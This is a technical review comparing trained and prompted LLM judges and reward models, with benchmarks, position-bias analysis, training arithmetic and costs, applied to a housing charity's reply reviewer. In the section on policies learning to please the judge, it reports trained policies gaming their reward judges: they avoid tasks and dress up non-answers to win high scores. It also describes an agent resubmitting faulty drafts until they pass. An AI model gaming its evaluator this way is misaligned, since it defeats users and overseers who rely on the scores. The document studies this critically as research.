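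Longer output doesn't always mean better reasoning. J1's judge grew wordier and less accurate when trained with a bonus for varied output, and RM-R1's 14B judge, trained without distillation, grew long-winded before its reward collapsed. Both cases involve training, so they don't show that a prompted model gets worse when it thinks for too long. But they suggest that a builder should measure accuracy at each compute setting instead of choosing the highest setting by default.

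After reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM produced longer outputs on reasoning questions, and its score on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 79.2% to 83.8%. On safety pairs, its outputs became slightly shorter, but its score still rose from 87.0% to 88.0%. A builder can similarly vary a prompted judge's effort, using a high setting for sums and dates and a low one for questions of tone.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1 as a judge

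Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek concluded that long reasoning couldn't significantly improve a general judge. They prompted R1 to judge only a sample of 300 RewardBench items because it was slow and expensive to run, and it averaged 84.9%. A judge with 236 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V2.5 on filtered critiques, scored 85.3%. But Whitehouse and colleagues measured R1 at 90.6% on the same benchmark.

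| RewardBench category | R1, DeepSeek's 300 items | R1, J1's developers | DeepSeek's 236B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| Hard chat | 73.7 | 83.6 | 72.5 |
| Safety | 73.3 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 95.6 | 97.4 | 84.3 |
| Average | 84.9 | 90.6 | 85.3 |

The sample was too small to rank R1 below the 236B judge, because the gap between them was only 0.4 points. If the sample kept the benchmark's proportions, it had about 46 hard chat pairs and 74 safety pairs, and the margin of error on the average was about ±4.4 points.

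Sampling luck is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two measurements of R1. If R1's score on the full benchmark was 90.6%, its score on a random sample of 300 would usually be within about 4 points of that, but DeepSeek's figure is 5.7 points lower. Safety accounts for 3.3 of those points and hard chat for 2.5, while the small differences in the other two categories cancel out. The hard chat gap could be due to chance, since a 10-point difference on 46 pairs is not unusual, but the safety gap is larger than chance would normally produce.

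Neither paper states which prompt R1 received. DeepSeek's appendix prints two prompts for comparing responses, one that asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each and one that asks for the best. J1's main prompt asks for a verdict. The choice between scores and a verdict probably isn't enough to explain the 5.7-point gap. J1's 8B judge performed almost the same either way. Of DeepSeek's two 27B judges, the one that gave scores did 2.6 points better, partly because their training data differed.

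The criteria in the prompts are a more likely cause. Both of DeepSeek's prompts list instruction-following, usefulness, detail and relevance, and neither mentions harm. If a user asks how to make a weapon, a short refusal does badly on at least the first three criteria, while a full answer does well on all four. With J1's prompt, the judge picks the response that follows the instructions better and has higher quality, but it chooses its own criteria, so it can put safety first.

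DeepSeek's trained judges scored about 88% on safety with criteria like these, but their training had included labelled examples of when to refuse, whereas R1 had only the prompt. Safety scores also depended heavily on the instructions in Jayarao and colleagues' results, where a rubric helped their small model more than reasoning did. This explanation would account for the pattern in the table, but it remains a guess until someone runs R1 on the same items with both prompts.

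Even if DeepSeek's measurement was right, it wouldn't show that long reasoning adds little, because R1 and the 236B judge differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. R1 also has a large lead on reasoning pairs that the average doesn't show. It scored 95.6%, the highest of any judge in DeepSeek's tests, against 84.3% for the 236B judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lead and suggest that longer reasoning could help DeepSeek-GRM on tasks with checkable answers.

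J1 reports the same division. R1 scored 2.5 points higher than J1's 70B judge on the reasoning pairs and 5.5 points lower on safety. For the housing charity, longer reasoning is worth paying for when a reply contains a calculation or a legal deadline. If the reviewer keeps approving replies that break a house rule, the charity should write the rule into the prompt before it pays for more reasoning.

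## Which tasks and biases separate trained from prompted judges

In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that prompted DeepSeek-R1 is better when a task has a checkable answer, while their 70B judge, J1, is better when quality is a matter of preference.

| Test | J1 70B | R1, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.9 | 97.4 |
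| PPE Preference | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| RewardBench, chat | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 90.1 | 83.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 91.9 | 86.4 |

R1 leads on all three tests with checkable answers, but much of that lead comes from the base model. On PPE Correctness, J1's judge built on Qwen3-32B, which already reasons, scored 76.8%, and Xu et al. measured 75.6% for the 32B RM-R1 built on DeepSeek's reasoning model. Both scores are close to R1's.

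### What the preference claim can bear

J1 leads by about 30 of 456 pairs on hard chat and about 41 of 740 on safety, so neither lead is likely to be luck. But J1's developers chose their final model by its RewardBench score, which favours J1 on these categories. Many of the hard chat pairs come from an older benchmark, LLMBar, in which the worse answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. J1's WildChat training pairs have the same design, so J1 had already trained on thousands of questions of this kind.

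PPE Preference is a more direct test of what people like, because its labels are users' own votes. R1 leads on it by 1.7 points, or roughly 170 pairs, which is probably more than chance.

A prompted model can also do well on safety. Xu et al. tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without training it to judge, and it scored 97.5% on RewardBench's safety pairs and 87.9% on hard chat. J1's results therefore support only the claim that it is better than R1 at noticing answers to the wrong question and at judging refusals when the prompt states no policy on them. They don't show that training makes a judge better at predicting human preference.

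### Verdicts that change with the order

Untrained Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on 44.1% of PPE Correctness pairs when the two responses swapped places. J1's usual training cut this to 36.8%, and its consistency reward cut it to 28.7%. With the consistency reward, the share of verdicts that were right in both orders rose 4.8 points, and the share that were wrong in both rose 3.3 points. Using a larger model helped more than the reward did, and J1's 70B judge changed 21.9% of its verdicts without the consistency reward. Scoring each response separately replaces changed verdicts with ties, on 9.4% of pairs for the 8B judge and 13.7% for the 70B judge.

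A judge's verdict is less reliable if it changes when the two responses are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. A single verdict matched the label on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the responses didn't change the verdict, and on 47–51% of pairs where it did. The second range has to be close to 50%, because one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges were wrong about a third of the time.

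The same paper describes a simple classifier trained to predict these changes from the judge's internal activations just before its verdict, so the judge needs to run only once. This requires access to the activations, which the housing charity would have with a small judge on its own machines but usually not with a rented frontier model.

### J4R: treating both orders as one question

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, built position bias into the training algorithm. The team, at Salesforce, trained a 7B judge on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions. For each pair, the judge writes 32 outputs, 16 with the right answer first and 16 with it second. Ordinary GRPO would treat these as two separate questions. J4R's method compares each output both with all 32 and with the 16 in the same order, then adds the two advantages:

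$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(\text{all 32})}{\text{std}(\text{all 32})} + \frac{r - \text{mean}(\text{same order})}{\text{std}(\text{same order})}$$

A judge that always picks the first answer is right in all 16 outputs for one order of a pair and wrong in all 16 for the other. Ordinary GRPO compares each output only with others for the same order, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pairs on which it is most biased. J1's consistency reward doesn't help, since every output earns 0. Comparing all 32 outputs together gives a mean reward of 0.5, so the normalized advantage is +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

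If the judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other, a right verdict gets 0.58 + 1 = +1.58 in the easier order and 1.73 + 1 = +2.73 in the harder one. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the verdicts that overcome the bias. When the team used only the comparison across all 32 outputs, right verdicts in both orders got the same credit, and the judge's JudgeBench score stayed at its starting 49.1%. With both comparisons, it rose to 56.9%.

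Ordinary GRPO on the same data reached 52.0%, and showing every pair in both orders as separate items reached 51.7%. J4R's lead over each is only about 17 or 18 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. J4R also leads on the team's own benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. It scores 45.0% there, against 41.3% for ordinary GRPO and 42.0% for showing both orders.

ReasoningJudgeBench also lets us compare trained judges with prompted reasoning models on the same pairs. Most of its answers come from GPT-4o, and the team matched the right and wrong answers for length. The paper reports how often each judge was right in both response orders and how often it chose the same response in both. The other two columns are calculated by subtraction.

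| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, prompted | 73.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 69.4 | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 65.1 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 58.5 | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, trained | 46.4 | 20.0 | 33.6 |
| J4R 7B, trained | 45.0 | 35.9 | 19.0 |
| CompassJudger 7B, J4R's starting point | 37.8 | 29.4 | 32.8 |

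J4R changed its verdict less often than R1 when the order of the answers was swapped, but it was wrong in both orders more than twice as often. Training reduced the share of verdicts that changed by about 14 percentage points, but almost half of the verdicts that stopped changing became wrong in both orders. J4R's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, rose by less than 2 points on both ReasoningJudgeBench and JudgeBench. Like J1's consistency reward, this training made the judge more consistent but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

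According to its abstract, J4R beats GPT-4o by 6.7%. That is a relative gain over a GPT-4o average listed as 47.2%, but GPT-4o's three benchmark scores in the same table average 48.8%, so J4R's lead is about 1.6 points. The lead comes from JudgeBench, whose pairs GPT-4o wrote, while GPT-4o scored higher on PPE.

RM-R1 is probably better than the table suggests. Xu et al. found that the 32B version built on DeepSeek's model was right on 95.4% of PPE's mathematics pairs when each pair was shown in one random order. A judge that accurate should be right in both orders on at least about 91% of the pairs, but Xu and colleagues report 79.0%. They may have tested the other 32B version or lost some of its long outputs.

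The gap between trained and prompted judges also depends on the subject. R1 beat RM-R1 by 17 points on ReasoningJudgeBench's mathematics pairs and by 6 on its everyday reasoning pairs, where even o1 scored only 58.2%.

J4R's training on reasoning alone made CompassJudger, which was already a good judge of chat, worse on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, lowering its score from 83.3% to 77.8%. The same training raised an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 72.4% to 76.5%, presumably because that model had more room to improve.

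### Biases in newer prompted models

Newer reasoning models' verdicts still depend on the order in which two options are shown. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and edited each one to add a flaw, such as test data leaking into training. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs and in a single order about 86% of the time, so it changed its verdict on about 16% of pairs when the order was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% in both orders and 66% in one, so it changed its verdict on about 46%.

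These rates aren't comparable with J4R's 19%, because the questions differ and the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also estimate that about 14% of the pairs are invalid, usually because a reviewer saw the edit as a reasonable alternative. Still, the difference between two Claude models on the same pairs shows that a newer model can have less position bias without any training by its user.

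Evidence on frontier models suggests that a verdict can change with the order of two designs because the judge gives different weight to a flaw it has identified. Xu and colleagues instead treat a changed verdict as a sign of guessing. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, a separate judge found that its explanation had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. In one published example, a model called it a red flag to leave failures out of a win rate when the flawed design came second, but defended the same choice when that design came first.

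Ebadian and colleagues also found that models preferred a flawed design because it gave more detail, admitted its own weakness or followed standard practice. Favoring standard practice resembles authority bias, in which a judge trusts a claim because of who supports it. Models were more accurate when told that one design contained a flaw, and when given a separate review of each design to read before choosing. A builder can put a similar warning in a prompt, and could get the reviews by having a model assess each draft in its own call.

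Other studies find similar problems. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in legal cases and found significant position bias in eight of its judge models. It tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared 12 judges, including GPT-5, with human raters:

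- **Position:** the judges kept their verdict after a swap in 64.8% of comparisons on average.
- **Length:** they chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for people. The gap was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar.
- **Related models:** GPT-5 favoured answers by an older GPT-4 model by 11 points.

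These averages probably overstate the bias in frontier models because they include small, older models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which had by far the strongest bias toward the first position.

RM-Bench comes closest to a shared test of length and style bias for trained and prompted judges, because some of its wrong answers are more elaborate than the right ones. J1's trained Qwen judge scored 90.3% on it and prompted R1 scored 88.6%, so training on judging gave little extra protection against these biases to a model that could already reason.

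### TIR-Judge: checking answers with code

Judges make some mistakes because they have to count or calculate in text. TIR-Judge, from a separate team based mostly at Google (Xu et al.), learns to write short Python programs while it judges. It alternates between reasoning about the responses and running code, using up to three programs before it gives a verdict.

In one example, a user asks for a letter in all capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, but found lower-case letters in the second, so the judge chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without a program and got 23 and 20. It concluded that both responses had failed, then chose the second for having more Os.

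The team made three main design choices:

- **Mixed tasks:** the 26,000 training examples include mathematics, code and instruction following, but also chat and safety, so that the judge learns when a program is no use.
- **Several formats:** the judge learns to score one response, compare two, and pick the best of a list.
- **No teacher needed:** training the version that learns from its own outputs took 29 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $690.

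A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns up to 1. A correct verdict earns only 0.1 if the program crashes or the format is wrong. On chat and safety questions, a correct verdict earns full credit only if the judge didn't use code.

The table breaks down PPE Correctness by subject, with each pair shown in one order. RM-R1 is the 32B version built on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

| Subject | RM-R1 32B, text only | TIR-Judge 8B | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
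|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 79.8 | 76.6 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 95.4 | 94.0 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 65.2 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 60.2 |
| Coding | 74.6 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Instruction following | 63.3 | 80.8 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| Average | 75.6 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |

TIR-Judge matches RM-R1, a text-only judge four times its size, but only because it does better on instruction following, where a program can count words or check capitals. The larger RM-R1 is ahead on the other four subjects. TIR-Judge leads the best text-only judge of similar size, a 7B RM-R1, by 8.8 points on average.

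The team trained the same judge on the same data with code switched off to isolate the effect of the tool. The version with code was better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs.

The tool alone did almost nothing for the untrained model, which scored 65.5% without it and 65.7% with it. A small model evidently has to learn how to use code well. (Xu et al. ran the Qwen models with their reasoning mode off, so the trained judge's 10-point gain partly reflects a weak starting point.)

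Without such training, Gemini improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness when given a code tool, 2.3 points above TIR-Judge. But its score on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%, partly because it sometimes kept calling the tool until it hit the limit. Developers could avoid this by offering the tool only when a reply contains something to calculate, such as the date a tenant's notice expires.

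### The 96% claim

TIR-Judge is reported to reach 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses. That figure divides TIR-Judge's 73.4% by Opus 4's 76.5%, which probably includes the benchmark's sixth domain, Ties. The table leaves out Ties, and Opus 4 averages 75.0% on the five domains it lists. On those five, TIR-Judge reaches about 98% of Opus 4's score.

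| RewardBench 2 domain | TIR-Judge 8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Factuality | 64.8 | 82.7 |
| Focus | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 89.5 |

The averages are similar, but the scores on factuality differ by 18 points. Running code helps little there, and a larger model has learned more facts. The trained judge could also run code, while the table lists no prompted model with a tool. Gemini's gains on PPE suggest that code would have helped Opus 4 with instruction following, and perhaps with mathematics.

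### Scoring one response at a time

Trained judges' advantage is clearest when they see a single response, as a reviewer often does. Xu et al. tested the same models on PPE Correctness with responses shown one at a time and side by side, giving half credit for ties.

| Judge | Comparing two responses | Scoring each one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 78.0 | 67.1 |
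| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| TIR-Judge 8B, no teacher | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| TIR-Judge 8B, with a teacher | 73.0 | 71.0 |

Gemini lost almost 13 points when it scored responses one at a time instead of comparing two, while TIR-Judge lost 2 to 5. TIR-Judge was trained to score single responses, with a reward that depended on ranking the right answer above the wrong one. Its advantage over Gemini shrank to about a point on RewardBench and JudgeBench, so the advantage may be limited to answers that a program can check.

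The newer models in the study by Ebadian and colleagues had the same weakness. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when it scored each experiment design alone, and Opus 5 fell to 68.8%. Giving the judge a fixed rubric written for each item didn't close the gap. The study tested no trained judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the strongest prompted model that Xu et al. tested this way, so TIR-Judge's lead may not hold against a 2026 frontier model.

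## Whether better verdicts on benchmarks make a better reviewer in use

A judge can score well on the benchmarks and still review badly in use. Most of the benchmarks test choices between answers, but a reviewer in use usually has to pass or reject a single draft, and there may be no better one available. It may also be checking a model that learns which drafts pass.

### A good ranking without a pass mark

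A judge can rank every pair of replies correctly even when no single pass mark separates the correct replies from the faulty ones. Suppose one tenant asks the housing charity about rent arrears, and the judge scores a correct reply 6 and a faulty one 4. Another tenant asks about repairs, and the judge scores a correct reply 9 and a faulty one 7. The judge's benchmark accuracy is 100%, but a pass mark of 6.5 would reject the correct reply about arrears and accept the faulty one about repairs. J1 and DeepSeek-GRM learned mostly from the order of scores within a question, which does not prevent this.

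Half the answers in a pairwise benchmark are the worse of their pair, while most answers in a working system are probably fine. If 50 of every 1,000 answers are faulty and the reviewer judges 80% of both faulty and correct answers correctly, it catches 40 faulty answers, misses 10 and rejects 190 correct ones. About five in six rejections are then false alarms, and staff may stop reading them carefully.

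### Choosing among code solutions

Picking the best of several answers is the use closest to the benchmarks. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters to do this for programming problems. A stronger model writes four solutions, the judge compares them two at a time, and the solution with the most votes wins. Unit tests supplied the rewards in training, but the judge doesn't see test results when it chooses.

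The team had plenty of old problems to train on, but these were easier than newer ones, and weaker models had written the solutions. They used a small set of newer problems, with solutions by stronger models, to decide how much each old example should count. An example gains weight if learning from it makes the judge better on the newer set. The judge trained this way scored 3.9 points higher on hard problems than one trained by simply adding the newer set to the training data.

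The table shows how many of the 131 test problems each method solved when DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote the solutions. The Claude models were prompted and used the same voting procedure.

| Method of choosing | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 83.2% | 67.2% |
| JURIST 1.7B | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 85.5% | 72.1% |
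| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| A perfect judge | 87.0% | 75.4% |

A 1.7B judge came close to a frontier model on this test, but the test can't rank the two. All four solutions were correct on 83 problems and all four were wrong on 17, so the judge's choice could affect the result on only the other 31. Sonnet solved 113 problems, JURIST 111 and DeepSeek-GRM 109. The 3.9-point gain from weighting the old data also amounts to only two or three of the roughly 61 hard problems.

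JURIST, a small judge trained for one narrow task, beat a more general trained judge about nine times its size, but only by two problems. The main baselines don't include the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the model JURIST started from, so they don't show how much of JURIST's accuracy came from training.

The 17 problems without a correct solution are more worrying for a reviewer, because a judge that only compares solutions will still pick a winner, and that winner will be wrong. If the charity's agent writes four replies that all give the wrong notice period, the judge will choose the best-written one. The charity would need a separate pass-or-fail check on the chosen reply.

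### Using the judge to train another model

A judge can also supply the reward for training another model, called the policy. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues used J1's recipe to train a judge from Qwen3-32B, then used its rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B as the policy.

They had the policy write 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, marked each answer right or wrong, which gave a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They trained the judge with GRPO to give the same marks. They then trained the policy on 3,000 other problems without answer keys, using the judge's scores as the reward.

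The table compares several judges in this role. The second column shows how often the judge correctly marked the policy's answers as right or wrong, where the paper reports it. The last two columns show the policy's scores afterwards on five mathematics contests and on a set of physics problems.

| Judge supplying the reward | Judge's accuracy | Policy, mathematics | Policy, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
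| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | – | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 56.6 | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 56.9 | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | – | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70.3 | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 81.1 | 43.4 | 18.8 |

A benchmark can be a poor predictor of how well a model does in this kind of use. The scalar model, which Whitehouse and colleagues describe as the best public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, improved the policy's mathematics score by less than a point. A prompted Qwen3-1.7B improved it by 3.6 points, although it marked answers only slightly better than chance.

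Training the 32B judge raised its accuracy by almost 11 points but raised the policy's mathematics average by only 1.5. Most of that gain comes from one contest, HMMT24, where the policy scored 33.3 with the trained judge and 26.7 with the prompted one. Those scores are exactly 10 and 8 out of 30, so they look like single runs over 30 problems, not the average of 16 runs that the paper describes. Without HMMT24, the trained judge's lead is 0.3 points. In a second experiment, where the judges also saw the correct answers, the lead is 2.1 points with HMMT24 and 0.9 without it. The 2.3-point lead on physics is better evidence for training, although the tiny prompted judge also did better on physics than the prompted 32B judge.

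Training didn't help when the judge was no stronger than the policy. The 1.7B judge learned almost nothing from judging answers like its own, and the policy did slightly worse with the trained judge than with the prompted one. Training the 32B judge on answers by a Llama model or by Qwen3-8B made it better at judging those answers, but didn't help the policy. If the charity trains a reviewer, it should therefore use drafts from its own agent, and it may have to retrain the reviewer when it changes the agent.

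Whitehouse and colleagues tested only a prompted judge on tasks without a checkable answer. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with itself as the judge, scoring pairs of its own answers, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 39.2% to 49.2%, compared with 47.2% for the policy trained with the scalar model. They left training a judge for these tasks to future work, so RLLM provides no evidence that it helps with replies that depend on taste.

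RLLM is also part of a longer report, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, that gives some support to prompting. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and prompted o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the correct one. People found that o3 was right in 94% of them. Other prompted judges that saw the correct answer were also highly accurate.

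### When the policy learns to please the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, tests whether a higher reward from the judge means a better model. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores both to train smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained on those judges' rewards.

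The smaller judges started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which gave more reward the closer their score was to the gold-standard judge's. GRPO mostly fixed their formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

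The researchers then trained three small policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, on each judge's rewards. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge before this training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, and how its policies' gold-standard scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training went on |
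| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every policy ended up with nearly the highest possible reward from the judge that trained it. The judges' agreement figures didn't predict whether the gold-standard judge would also rate the policy highly. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five, but its policies learned to exploit it. Policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement, kept improving by the gold-standard measure.

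The reasoning judges look clearly better on those figures. The researchers then read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that, in all of them, the policy had avoided the task and surrounded its non-answer with text that made it look like a good response. The gold-standard judge had been giving these outputs high scores.

The same policy also did well on the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. It won 89.6% of those comparisons, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, had also learned to write for the judge instead of the user, and it scored 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to o3's 86.8%.

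Gold-standard scores rose because the reasoning judges had copied the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, closely enough to share its weakness. Policies trained on the other judges found weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B didn't share, so it gave them lower scores. Neither group of policies became better at answering users. The judges trained without distillation did worse by the study's measure, but this isn't good evidence for distillation over reinforcement learning alone.

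The study also tested a prompted Qwen3-4B as the judge. The rewards it gave rose quickly, but the policies improved little according to the gold-standard judge. This is weak evidence about prompting a frontier model. Better evidence is that the prompted judges GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 were both fooled. The prompt for GPT-OSS-120B already told it to look for answers written to win a high score, and several rewrites of the prompt didn't help.

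This exploitation took a lot of training. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The charity's agent wouldn't get that much practice from a few rejected drafts, but a simpler problem can arise without any training. If the reviewer wrongly passes a faulty reply 10% of the time, and the agent resubmits it with small changes until it passes, the fault gets through within five attempts 41% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The charity could allow one rewrite and then send the reply to a member of staff. Staff should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, since the researchers discovered the exploitation by reading the outputs, not from any score.

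### A judge that gives everything full marks

A judge can also fail by giving nearly every output the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write plans that a second, unchanging model turns into programs. Half the reward depended on whether the program passed its tests, and the other half was a plan-quality score multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate.

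The team tried two sources for the quality score: a prompted Qwen2.5-7B with a detailed rubric, and a reward model they had trained on good plans and deliberately damaged copies. The prompted judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans. The whole system solved 52.3% of the test problems when the reward came only from the tests, 54.9% with the trained model's scores, and 51.5% with the prompted judge's scores.

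The arithmetic of GRPO explains why a constant score is useless. Let output i earn a test result t and a judge's score s with weight λ, and suppose that every output in the group gets the same score c:

$$r_i = t_i + \lambda c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{mean}(r) = \text{mean}(t) + \lambda c, \quad \text{std}(r) = \text{std}(t)$$

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{t_i - \text{mean}(t)}{\text{std}(t)}$$

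If the judge's score is constant and is added to the reward, it cancels out and has no effect on training. If the judge is the only source of reward, the policy learns nothing. In Han and colleagues' reward, the score multiplies another term instead, so a constant score of 1 leaves the tests and the improvement in success rate in the reward but removes any preference for better plans.

At the observed rate of top scores, all eight outputs in a group would get the top score about 69% of the time if the scores were independent. In the other groups, GRPO exaggerates the difference between outputs because it ignores the scale of the reward. If the judge alone supplies the reward and gives seven outputs 1.0 and the last 0.9, GRPO penalises the last as heavily as if it had scored zero.

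The comparison is not a fair test of prompting in general, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small chat model from 2024 and a frontier reasoning model might use more of the scale. The trained model wasn't a reasoning judge either, as it outputs only scores.

Some remedies don't need training. The March study replaced the single score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a judge that is 80% sure of a 9 and 20% sure of an 8 gives 8.8. This, like weighting votes by probability, works only if the builder can see the probabilities. The charity can also look for the problem before it relies on a reviewer. If the reviewer gives 95% of the first few hundred replies full marks, while staff find faults in 15% of them, the scores won't help staff decide which replies to check.

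### Critiques for an agent

A score doesn't identify what an agent should fix. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reward model that reads an agent's whole attempt at a task, including its searches and other tool calls. The model writes its reasoning, a short critique of the agent's mistakes and a score from 0 to 1. They first trained it to imitate judgements written by GPT-OSS-120B, then trained it with GRPO.

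The agents all started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows their results on GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions, and WebWalkerQA, which requires finding information on websites.

| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 |
| Untrained, with one revision after a critique | 25.2 | 35.5 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Trained on correct answers and scores | 36.9 | 45.3 |
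| Trained on correct answers, scores and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 |

In the last row, the agent revised each attempt during training after reading the critique, and GRPO compared the first attempts and the revisions in one group. The agent got no critique at test time, so it had learned to avoid some of the mistakes.

Adding the scores raised the GAIA result by about three questions out of roughly 100, which could easily be luck. Adding the critiques raised it by another seven. On WebWalkerQA the critiques added less than a point. The agent that trained on critiques also got two attempts per question while the others got one, which may explain some of the gain.

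The second row is the most relevant to the charity, whose agent would revise a draft once after reading a review. One critique improved an untrained agent's results on both tests, by about four questions on GAIA. The table has no agent given critiques from a prompted frontier model, so it doesn't show whether a builder has to train a model to write them. On GAIA, scores and critiques together did much better than scores alone, so a builder who does train a reviewer should keep its written critiques as well as its scores.

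### What a review costs

The main practical argument for a small trained judge is that it's cheap to run. Let n be the number of tokens in a verdict, v the number of votes, p the price per token, T the cost of training and N the number of reviews the judge does before someone replaces it. The cost of one review is

$$C = n \times v \times p + \frac{T}{N}$$

A prompted judge has no training cost, so T is zero. If the trained judge costs less per review before training is counted, it breaks even after

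$$N = \frac{T}{n_f v_f p_f - n_t v_t p_t}$$

reviews, where f marks the frontier model and t the trained judge. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, training never pays for itself.

The March study describes its hardware in enough detail to estimate T. Fine-tuning a judge took 8 A100 GPUs about ten hours for each pass through the data, with two or three passes. Reinforcement learning took 32 A100s about 20 hours per 100 steps, with 100 to 200 steps. The total for a judge of 4 or 8 billion parameters is 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or $1,600 to $3,040 at the $2 an hour that Qin and colleagues use for an A100. TIR-Judge cost less, about $690.

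J1's verdicts are about 500 tokens long, and its developers tested it with up to 32 votes. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the small judge costs $1 per million output tokens and the frontier model $15. One vote by the small judge then costs $0.0005, and 32 votes cost $0.016. The frontier model's cost depends heavily on how long it reasons, so the table uses three lengths. In the March study, the 8B judge that copied high-effort reasoning averaged about 980 tokens, close to the shortest length. Training costs $3,000.

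| Frontier model's reasoning | Cost per review | Break-even against 1 vote | Break-even against 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
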